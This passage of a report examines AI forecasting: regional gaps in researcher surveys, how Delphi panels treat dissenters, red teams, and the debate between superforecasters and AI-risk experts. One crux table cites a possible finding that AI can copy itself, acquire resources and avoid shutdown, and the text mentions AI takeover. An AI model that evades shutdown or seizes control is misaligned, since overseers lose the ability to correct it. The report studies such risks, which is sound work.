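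In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents with a first degree from Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those with one from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The next survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the survey's overall results. AI Impacts' short notice about the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has no regional comparison, so it doesn't show whether the gap persisted.

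| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Respondents with an Asian first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 44 years earlier than North Americans |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Significantly earlier than North Americans |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 11 years earlier than all other regions combined |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | Not in the notice |

The gaps of 44 and 11 years don't show that the regions converged, because the first is between Asia and North America and the second is between Asia and everywhere else. The surveys also had different respondents, and the later ones were much larger.

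If advanced AI arrives early, the Asian group will have been closer. In 2016 it forecast 2046, and respondents as a whole gave almost the same date in 2023. In that year's survey, the median respondent with an Asian first degree gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, compared with 5 per cent among North Americans and Europeans. By December 2024 the median for the whole survey had also reached 10 per cent. In both cases other researchers later moved towards the Asian group's view, but that doesn't show the view was right, and none of these forecasts can be scored yet.

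### Wording, language and a shared literature

Small changes in wording affect the answers to these surveys more than region does. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach certain probabilities, and the other half how probable it would be after certain numbers of years. Respondents given the first version put an even chance 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year gap between regions.

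The surveys also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The two should mean nearly the same thing, but in 2023 the even-chance date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey, with dates of 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks.

Random assignment means that one region didn't simply get more of the optimistic wording, but people in different regions may still understand the same words differently. The published questions are in English, and someone answering in a second language could easily miss the instruction to consider only whether a machine is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

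Answers to the risk questions suggest that wording matters here. On a question about extinction or permanent loss of power, the Asian group's median was twice the North American group's. On a different question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, with extinction as an example, both groups' medians were 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues have released their anonymised data, so a researcher could check whether the 11-year gap is similar under every wording. If it is, a misunderstanding of one phrase is less likely to explain the gap.

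The surveys don't sample people who work outside the Western literature. Everyone invited in 2023 had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, so they had probably read many of the same papers. A researcher with a first degree from Beijing may have spent an entire career in California. Of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. Only 72 had studied anywhere else, which is too few to say much about Africa or Latin America.

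### Panels outside the West

Recruiting experts from many countries doesn't guarantee that they draw on different literatures either. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries that MIT researchers ran in late 2025. Its members included people from Oxford, MIT, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton, and three of the study's core authors work at the University of Queensland. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

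Those judgments can't be scored until 2030, and some will be hard to score even then. IDM gives no comparison between regions, so the study doesn't show whether its international membership changed the results.

There also seems to be no AI forecasting panel based in China, India, Africa or Latin America with a published record of scored forecasts. Japan is a partial exception among non-Western countries. Its government has run large surveys of expected technological developments since 1971 and has later checked which ones happened. An organiser could look there for experienced forecasters, though a record on technology in general may not transfer to AI.

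On present evidence, only one of these groups, researchers who studied in Asia, gives forecasts that differ from the rest in the direction that would offset recent underestimates of AI capabilities. Recruiting more of them would probably help only modestly. They made up 39 per cent of the regional comparison in 2023. If their dates really are 11 years earlier than the others', raising their share to 80 per cent would make the survey's overall date about four and a half years earlier, treating that date as a simple average. The overall date became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so an organiser who can make only one change might do better to ask the existing panel again a year later.

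## What does the Delphi method do to minority views?

In the Delphi method, the organiser questions the same panel again within days or weeks, so members react mostly to what the others said rather than to new events. Answers are anonymous, which should protect a lone dissenter from louder or more senior colleagues. But the dissenter still sees how the others answered, which can change their mind for bad reasons as well as good ones.

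### The procedure

*How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces Delphi to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, were testing how well groups of experts predict. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) later described the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel was fairly mixed, with four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and by the end the highest was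 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment showed only that the procedure can produce agreement.

In its classic form, the procedure has five steps:

1. Members answer a questionnaire privately. Sometimes an earlier, open round lets them propose the questions.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half of the answers.
3. Members whose answers lie outside the middle half reconsider or defend them in writing.
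4. The organiser circulates these reasons without names, and everyone answers again.
5. When the answers stop changing much, the organiser takes the median of the last round as the panel forecast.

Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend about three rounds. Dissenters can persuade others only through their written reasons, and Rowe and Wright note that laboratory studies often leave these out.

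### One dissenter among six

Suppose six people forecast the year a robot will first be able to do any ordinary chore in a house it has never seen. Five say 2030 and the sixth, Mei, says 2045. The median and both quartiles are 2030, so only Mei's forecast falls outside the middle half.

If the organiser sends back only these figures, Mei learns that she is 15 years from the typical answer, but not why. The others may know something she doesn't, or they may all have read the same article. Suppose she assumes she has missed something and moves her answer two-thirds of the way towards the median, to 2035. The other five see that the median matches their own answer and don't change it.

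Suppose the organiser also circulates reasons. Mei writes that robots must learn chores in real homes, and that building enough robots to collect the data will take over a decade. Two of the five had assumed simulated homes would be enough, and they move their forecasts to 2035 and 2036. Another member describes a recent success with simulation, and Mei comes down to 2042.

| Round | Median | Mean | Spread | Squared error of mean if 2030 is right | Squared error of mean if 2040 is right |
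|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2030 | 2032.5 | 31.3 | 6.3 | 56.3 |
| After median and quartiles only | 2030 | 2030.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| After reasons as well | 2032.5 | 2033.8 | 19.5 | 14.7 | 38.0 |

Without reasons, the spread falls by almost nine-tenths, regardless of when the robot arrives. The mean becomes more accurate if the right year is 2030 and less accurate if it is 2040. With 2040 as the right year, Mei's new answer misses by five years, as her old one did, so the average individual error doesn't change. By the diversity prediction theorem, the collective error therefore rises by as much as the spread falls.

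The median is 2030 both before and after Mei gives way, so an organiser who publishes only the median would publish the same forecast but lose most of the evidence that anyone disagreed. Only the exchange of reasons changed the median, because it persuaded other people to change their forecasts. A persuasive argument can be wrong, though, and if the robot arrived in 2030, the exchange would have made the forecast worse.

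Mei might also get tired of the questionnaires and leave. The spread would then fall to zero without anyone changing their mind. Rowe and Wright report that Delphi panels tend to lose members after each round, so an organiser who wants to measure persuasion should compare the first and last answers of the people who stayed.

### When can moving towards the group improve accuracy?

Suppose the organiser sends back the mean, c, and each member moves some fraction w of the way from their own answer, x, towards it. The new mean is:

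c − cov(w, x)

The last term is the covariance, across members, between how far people move and where they started. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, w is the same for everyone and the covariance is zero. The variance of the forecasts falls to a quarter of what it was, but the mean stays the same. A panel can therefore reach near-agreement without its mean forecast becoming any more or less accurate.

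When panelists revise toward the mean, the mean improves only if people on the wrong side of it move further than people on the right side. Suppose four people forecast 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, with a mean of 2034, and the right answer is 2040. If the two lowest move halfway to the mean and the others stay put, the new mean is 2035. If the two highest move halfway instead, the new mean is 2033.

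The median is harder to shift. In a panel with an odd number of members, it stays the same if the member with the middle answer doesn't change it and the others move towards that answer without passing it. The median can therefore become more accurate only if the middle member changes their answer or someone else moves past it.

The first large test of the Delphi method suggests that some people move toward the group's answer when they see it. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments at RAND in which groups of 11 to 30 students estimated facts such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they normally saw the median and quartiles. Their answers converged, and the median improved more often than it got worse, though the improvement was small. In one experiment with 20 questions, the median became more accurate on eight, became less accurate on four and was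 just as accurate as before on the other eight.

### Is agreement a sign of accuracy?

Groups that agree more in the first round may be slightly more accurate. In Dalkey's experiments, the spread of the first answers had a correlation of 0.26 with the error of their median, which was weaker than he had expected. But in *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) finds that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well their panel performs.

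Agreement in the last round is even harder to interpret, because the feedback has helped to produce it. Mei's panel has a final spread of 3.5 when members see only the median and quartiles, and 19.5 when they also see reasons. Someone who saw only these figures would probably trust the first result more, even though the feedback behind it only made one member uncomfortable.

### Do people learn from one another or conform?

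One explanation for why Delphi panels' answers improve, known as the theory of errors, is that people who know less are more willing to change their answers. They move towards the group while better-informed members stay put, which pulls the mean towards the truth. The rival explanation is that people change their answers because they are in the minority, in which case well-informed dissenters give way as readily as badly informed ones.

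Both explanations can be partly true. Dalkey found that how much people changed their answers depended on how far their first answer was from the median and also on how far it was from the truth. Conformity could explain the first relationship, but it explains the second less easily because the students didn't know the true answers.

Rowe and Wright (1996) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of answering twice. Between rounds, one group got no feedback, another saw means and medians, and a third saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy rose even without feedback, so part of what looks like learning from a panel may come from thinking again. It rose most in the group that saw reasons. People in that group changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, while the larger changes in the other two groups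 did not.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, a 2014 work that reviews the method, reports that a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl found that feedback of either statistics or arguments worked better than no feedback. Rowe and Wright had earlier cited two studies in which feedback made no difference or did harm, so the value of sending back only a median seems to vary with the task. Rowe and Wright recommend sending a median or mean together with reasons from every member. The classic version asks only outliers for their reasons, so if five people near the median all say 2030, the panel may never learn whether they have five different reasons or share the same bad one.

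Delphi participants who change their scores cite both reflection and other people's views. In three medical Delphi surveys, participants gave 2,298 reasons for changing a score. The most common, with 482 mentions, was having had time to think. Another 424 involved considering somebody else's point of view, and 291 of those came from seeing other participants' scores. These answers probably understate conformity, because few people would say they gave in to the majority.

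### How much pressure does a majority exert?

Sackman, who worked at RAND, where Delphi was developed, sharply criticizes the method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He argues that members learn the "correct" answer from the median and that the procedure then rewards them for moving toward it. He adds that by the third or fourth round, even stubborn members may give in to spare everyone another questionnaire.

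He compares this with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room with a single stationary point of light and asked how far it moved. Such a light appears to drift when there is nothing to compare it with. People who first judged alone gave different distances. Once they heard one another's answers, they converged within about three sessions, although the right answer was zero.

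Someone forecasting a distant technology, like someone in that dark room, has little to check an answer against. But a forecaster can ask for evidence, and an exchange of reasons may supply it, so Sackman's comparison is most convincing for Delphi studies that send panelists only numbers.

More recent experiments find less conformity than he feared. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, studied conformity among people forecasting Australian rules football. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, then ran an experiment without real panels. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. After answering each question, participants saw 6 to 18 other answers, with reasons, that the researchers had collected earlier. Two-thirds of these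 answers always contradicted the participant's own.

Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but less confident participants did not. Seeing three reasons for each side instead of one had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did the number of answers participants saw.

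Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so there was no net gain. This is weak evidence against real Delphi panels, because the researchers showed everyone, even people who were right, a majority that disagreed with them. In a real panel, someone who is right will often see a majority that agrees with them.

The same result offers some support for the theory of errors. Most people began with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, and opinion was evenly split on the other two. More answers therefore started right than wrong, so equal numbers of changes from each group mean that wrong answers changed at a higher rate. For example, if 65 out of 100 answers start right, and five right and five wrong answers change, then about 8 per cent of the right answers change and about 14 per cent of the wrong ones.

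Yes-or-no questions may also hide some conformity, since people may yield more easily when they can change their answer a little at a time. Mei could move from 2045 to 2035 and still believe the robot would arrive late, but Bolger and colleagues' participants could only keep their answer or reverse it.

The most worrying case for AI panels is a mistake that most members share. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment with factual and logical questions, in which people saw only a summary of others' answers before revising their own. Social influence was substantial, and it made answers worse where people were confident in wrong ones. Anonymity hides names and job titles, but members can still notice a confident tone. Bolger and Wright warn in their review, *Improving the Delphi process*, that members may treat a colleague's confidence as a mark of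 status when it is a poor guide to expertise.

Writing out the reasons for a minority view may give it some protection. In a Delphi on farming and forestry policy, members tended to move towards the majority, but those who answered the arguments with extreme views of their own tended to keep those views. Representatives of interest groups were also less likely than other members to change their views. An organiser can't assume that people who keep their views know more, since some may have more at stake.

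### Is Delphi more accurate overall?

Rowe and Wright's reviews are favourable to Delphi. In their count, it did better than a simple average of separate or first-round answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Against ordinary meetings, it did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. But their paper *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of consulting a group.

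Of the 12 favourable studies, only five reported a significant increase in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, such as better results more often than not. Counting studies also doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

The exceptions are useful to someone planning a mixed panel:

- Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would happen, in a study by Parenté and colleagues.
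- Computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions, according to Jolson and Rossow.
- Sniezek found no substantial gain from Delphi when all the members had the same information.

The last result suggests that exchanging answers helps little when all the panel's members have read the same analyses. The second result suggests that outsiders recruited to a panel may revise their answers in the wrong direction on the technical parts of a question. An organiser could reduce that risk by splitting the question. In the robot example, engineers could estimate how much data a robot needs, and economists could estimate how fast companies would build the robots that collect it.

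Fred Woudenberg was much more critical of Delphi in his 1991 review, *An Evaluation of Delphi*. He found no evidence that it was more accurate than other methods of collecting judgments, and concluded that panelists reached consensus mainly because the statistical feedback pressured them to conform. Rowe and Wright's tallies suggest that Delphi is in fact more accurate than a simple average or an ordinary meeting. But their finding that giving panelists reasons as feedback works better than giving them averages is compatible with Woudenberg's conclusion about conformity.

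Comparisons of Delphi with ordinary meetings depend heavily on how the meetings are run. In an experiment by Campbell, students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the other groups on two. Sackman objected that the other groups were a poor stand-in for a competent committee because they had no leader and had to follow a timetable designed to match the Delphi rounds. The indicators were also related to one another, so the 13 wins are weaker evidence than 13 independent ones would be.

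Sackman had a more basic complaint about effort. As a member of a Delphi panel on home communications, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or one every 19 seconds, and told the organisers that he had no confidence in his answers. If the median they are shown comes from hurried guesses, members have little reason to think that the group knows more than they do. LEAP's experts typically spend several minutes on each question.

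He concluded that conventional Delphi was "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and recommended that governments and companies stop using it. That goes further than his evidence, since he acknowledged that he hadn't surveyed all the applications and had suggested rather than proved that most results were invalid. The later studies justify concluding only that Delphi can modestly improve on a simple average when members know different things and explain their answers, and that a consensus deserves little extra trust when members were shown only the group's medians.

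### What happened to technology forecasts

Most of these experiments used students and questions with known answers. Japan's national technology surveys offer a more realistic test, because they ask many specialists when particular technologies will arrive. Official checks two decades or more after the first survey counted roughly two-thirds of its topics as wholly or partly realised.

Such a count is generous. If a panel forecast a technology for 1980 and it arrived in 1990, a check in 1995 would count it as realised, despite the ten-year error. "Partly realised" also leaves room for judgment. The topics that never happened show that some forecast dates were too early, but the count doesn't show which technologies arrived much sooner than expected. The panel would therefore look optimistic even if it had been equally prone to both mistakes.

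In *The Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2004), Gunther Tichy examined Austria's technology Delphi and found that members who rated themselves most expert were more optimistic than the others. If less specialised members defer to them, a Delphi will spread that optimism to the whole panel. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too cautious, so such deference might have made them more accurate, but an organiser can't know in advance whether it will help.

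### Designs that keep disagreement visible

A Delphi organiser doesn't have to aim for agreement. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when members' forecasts differ for fundamental reasons. Several versions of Delphi build on that advice.

Murray Turoff proposed the **policy Delphi** around 1970 to set out the strongest opposing positions on an issue. Members rate options on scales such as desirability and feasibility. In AI forecasting, the method is better suited to questions about what governments should do than to questions about dates. Two people can agree that a licensing scheme is feasible but disagree about whether it is desirable, and averaging the two ratings would hide that.

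Other organisers **report clusters of opinion**. Suppose seven people forecast 2030 for the household robot and five forecast 2045. The median is 2030, which ignores the second group, and the mean is about 2036, which nobody chose. A report could instead give both dates, the number of people behind each and the assumption that divides them. If the assumption is that simulated homes provide good enough training data, readers will know which research results to watch.

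The organiser still has to decide what counts as a cluster. Twelve answers scattered at random between 2030 and 2045 will often contain a gap. Grouping people by their reasons before comparing their dates makes it harder to mistake such a gap for a difference in outlook.

In a **real-time Delphi**, members work on a shared online form with no separate rounds. They see the current median and other people's reasons, and can revise their answers until the study closes. This is quicker, but the first people to answer may influence everyone after them. If Mei sees a median of 2030 before she answers, the organiser may never learn that she would have said 2045. The organiser can prevent this by hiding the median and reasons from each member until they have entered a first answer, and by keeping that answer on record.

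The **IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more conversation. Members first research a question and answer it privately, usually giving the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who asks what evidence supports each end of the range and whether people understood the question the same way. Finally, each member makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines them. Members don't have to agree, so Mei could learn from the discussion and still submit 2045, without conceding anything in front of the others.

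The evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. Rowe and Wright review studies of the nominal group technique, an older method with the same sequence of private estimate, discussion and private estimate. Two studies found the technique more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. In one of Dalkey's experiments, small groups discussed 20 questions after receiving the usual feedback. When they answered again in private, the median improved on nine questions and worsened on eight. Answering privately at the end lets dissenters keep their view, but it can't undo the influence of an eloquent panellist who is wrong.

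### Delphi studies of AI

Delphi studies about AI have often asked participants about priorities and policies, so it is hard to use accuracy to judge how the studies treat minority views. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, used a real-time Delphi to examine how governments and international bodies might regulate artificial general intelligence. Participants rated possible rules and institutions and could comment on them. Comments preserve objections that an average rating would hide, but no later event will show whether the majority or the objectors rated a proposal correctly.

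The same is true of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' Delphi ranking of AI forecasting methods. No method received more than eight ratings. With eight, an average of 4.5 out of 5 could mean that four people gave the method a 4 and four gave it a 5, or that seven gave it a 5 and one, whose reasons a reader would want to know, gave it a 1.

LEAP could come to work like a Delphi, although it isn't one, because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the panel's medians. Members who answer a repeated question may already know what the others said. The gap between experts' and superforecasters' ratings of AI's impact shrank by about half between 2025 and 2026. Both groups had seen another year of AI progress, which could explain the change, but they could also have read each other's answers. Asking members whether they had seen the earlier results would help separate the two explanations.

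In LEAP's first FrontierMath forecast, nearly a quarter of the experts gave figures far above the median, and these have turned out closer than the median to the score that AI has since reached. In a classic Delphi, the organiser would have asked this minority to explain their figures, and everyone else would have read their reasons before answering again. If the organiser had sent back only the median, the easiest revision for the minority would have been to lower their forecasts, moving them away from that score.

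## Do red teams and organised disagreement improve forecasts?

A Delphi organiser can ask panellists who disagree with the majority for their reasons. But if everyone agrees, or the few dissenters argue badly, nobody tests the majority's reasoning unless the organiser arranges for someone to attack it.

### Four ways to organise a disagreement

In the household-robot example, five people forecast 2030 and Mei forecasts 2045. The organiser could appoint one of the five as a devil's advocate, who argues against 2030 while still believing it. The advocate's own forecast stays at 2030, so the panel forecast changes only if the argument persuades someone. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that in a variant called dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative.

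Mei herself is a sincere dissenter. The panel's mean includes her forecast, which moves it from 2030 to 2032.5 even if nobody listens to her.

A red team reviews a finished forecast and need not make one of its own. It might find that all five panellists relied on the same video of a robot in its maker's test kitchen. That would be a sign of shared bias, but the forecast date would change only if the organiser adjusted it or sent it back to the panel.

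In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test that could settle their disagreement (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Mei and a colleague might agree to watch whether, by the end of 2028, a robot trained only in simulated homes can do ten ordinary chores in a real one. Each would say beforehand how far the result would move the date they forecast. Neither has to change a forecast before the test, so any gain in accuracy may come only afterwards.

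### What experiments on dissent have measured

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled comparisons of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an "expert approach", in which people receive one recommendation and no criticism of it. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry had no consistent advantage over it. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk describe past research more positively, as showing that both techniques improve group performance.

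Studies of organised dissent often measure performance by something other than accuracy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to make their plans. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied whether three-person groups kept putting money into a losing option. Better assumptions probably help forecasters too, but a panel that reasons carefully can still be wrong if all its members lack the same piece of information.

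Much of the research did involve prediction, according to Schweiger, using multiple-cue tasks in which people estimate an unknown number from several clues and the researcher compares each estimate with the right answer. The results were inconclusive. Schweiger also found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the outcome, which casts doubt on how earlier researchers set up the two techniques. In these tasks the experimenter also decides how the clues relate to the answer, whereas someone forecasting AI can't be sure that last year's relationship still holds.

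Dissent seems to work better when it is sincere. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew believed the assigned position, one the group knew did not, and one whose beliefs the group did not know. The sincere minority led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates did, even the one who believed the assigned position, so the assignment itself may weaken the argument. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

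Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). She adds that a sincere challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. If so, a dissenter could help a panel by making the other members' errors less alike. If the error correlation among ten equally accurate people fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the panel would be worth 2.7 independent forecasters instead of 1.8. However, Nemeth and her colleagues counted and rated solutions, so their experiment doesn't show whether dissent makes errors less correlated.

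Outside the laboratory, the evidence on sincere dissent is less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) reviews research on companies whose managers disagree about strategy, and reports that four decades of studies had produced inconsistent findings.

The experiments by Bolger and colleagues and by Chen scored forecasts after people read opposing or varied reasons, but neither found a clear gain in accuracy. No experiment seems to have scored a panel's finished forecast before and after a red team attacked it. An organiser who already has a sincere dissenter therefore has little reason to appoint someone to play one, but can't assume that either will make the forecast more accurate.

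### Persuasion in the XPT

In the XPT, a large-scale attempt at persuasion, superforecasters and experts argued for months with a financial incentive to share persuasive arguments, but they still ended far apart on AI.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts' final median (%) | Superforecasters' final median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12 | 2.13 |
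| Human extinction | 3 | 0.38 |

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. Critics and participants blamed the tournament's design, which spread the discussion over 59 questions and relied mostly on written comments. Effort faded over the months, and about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some critics doubted that the experts included people who could make the strongest case for AI risk. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had been "unprepared to explain" why he thought AI was underhyped.

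Others suspected that the two groups had different starting points that no discussion would change. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

Nobody yet knows whether the arguments made the risk forecasts more accurate. Few of the tournament's questions could settle the dispute, because the organisers had chosen them and the two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the experts' median date for an AI system's first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Both dates proved too late, but the groups had not agreed beforehand what an early medal would imply about the risk of extinction.

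### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a follow-up to test these explanations and published the results in 2024. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

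Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists.

The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. All figures in the table are percentages.

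| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25 | 20 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 4–65 | 2.4–55 |
| Sceptical | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.0000001–3 | 0.0001–2 |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another now thought AI was more likely to take over without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

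Pooling all 22 people's forecasts would have shown the mean falling from about 14.5 to 12.1 per cent and the median from 3.5 to 2.2 per cent. The median would have depended on only two people, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. Both changes make the forecast more accurate if there is no catastrophe by 2100 and less accurate if there is one.

The study is better evidence about why people disagree. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong within a few decades, that killing everyone is hard, and that most arguments for the risk are theoretical. The concerned group stressed fast progress, commercial pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People can summarise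 an argument without understanding it deeply, but a lack of discussion no longer looks like the main reason they disagree.

### Which questions would change their minds?

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that would take about ten minutes to answer, and asked for more careful forecasts on four. For each crux, participants gave the probability of a yes, then the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the risk after a no from this rule:

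risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

The rule limits how likely a near-term question is to raise a low forecast sharply. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, the chance that they will later raise it to 1 per cent can be at most one in ten, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1 per cent forecast already contributes the full 0.1 per cent.

The table gives the groups' median answers, in percentages, for six cruxes that resolve by 2030. The concerned group's figure comes first in each entry. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they may not fit the rule exactly.

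| Crux | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25, 1 | 25, 1 | 22.8, 0.10 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20, 3 | 6, 0.10 | 32.4, 0.10 |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more | 30, 5 | 28, 1 | 16.7, 0.02 |
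| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80, 10 | 21, 0.10 | 21, 0.10 |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10, 20 | 20, 0.12 | 23.8, 0.10 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25, 10 | 25, 0.10 | 25, 0.10 |

The question about METR's findings did the most to bring opponents together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2 per cent, and Yael puts it at 22.9. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5 per cent and Blake's barely moves, so the gap grows from 22.7 to about 30.3 points. If METR doesn't find them by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate drops to 19.4 per cent and the gap shrinks to about 19.2. Blake thinks a yes is 15 per cent likely and Yael 31.5, which the researchers combine into 22.2 per cent. The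 expected gap is therefore:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is only one point smaller than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent. Most of this reduction comes from worried people becoming less concerned if nothing happens.

The researchers expected the question of whether alignment researchers would change their minds to widen the disagreement. The concerned group trusts alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the median sceptic would ignore their change of mind. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, so each side would learn most from people like itself.

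The groups disagreed strongly on some questions that were irrelevant to their main dispute, which was about the risk of extinction. They were 70 points apart on whether the US government would require testing, but the answer would not change the median person's estimate of that risk in either group. The question can show who forecasts policy better, but it can't settle the main dispute. The same is true of economic growth, a common subject for AI panels. Even novel mathematics, which the sceptics thought more likely than the concerned group did, would hardly change the sceptics' estimates of the risk.

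The groups' longer-term answers help explain why questions about the 2020s had so little effect. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40 per cent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity, and the median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

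Only a few of the crux rankings are reliable, because there were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and they spent ten minutes on most questions. But unlike the XPT, the exercise recorded how each participant expected to change their estimates in response to particular events. After 2030, the researchers can check whether participants changed them as predicted.

### Reviewing one argument step by step

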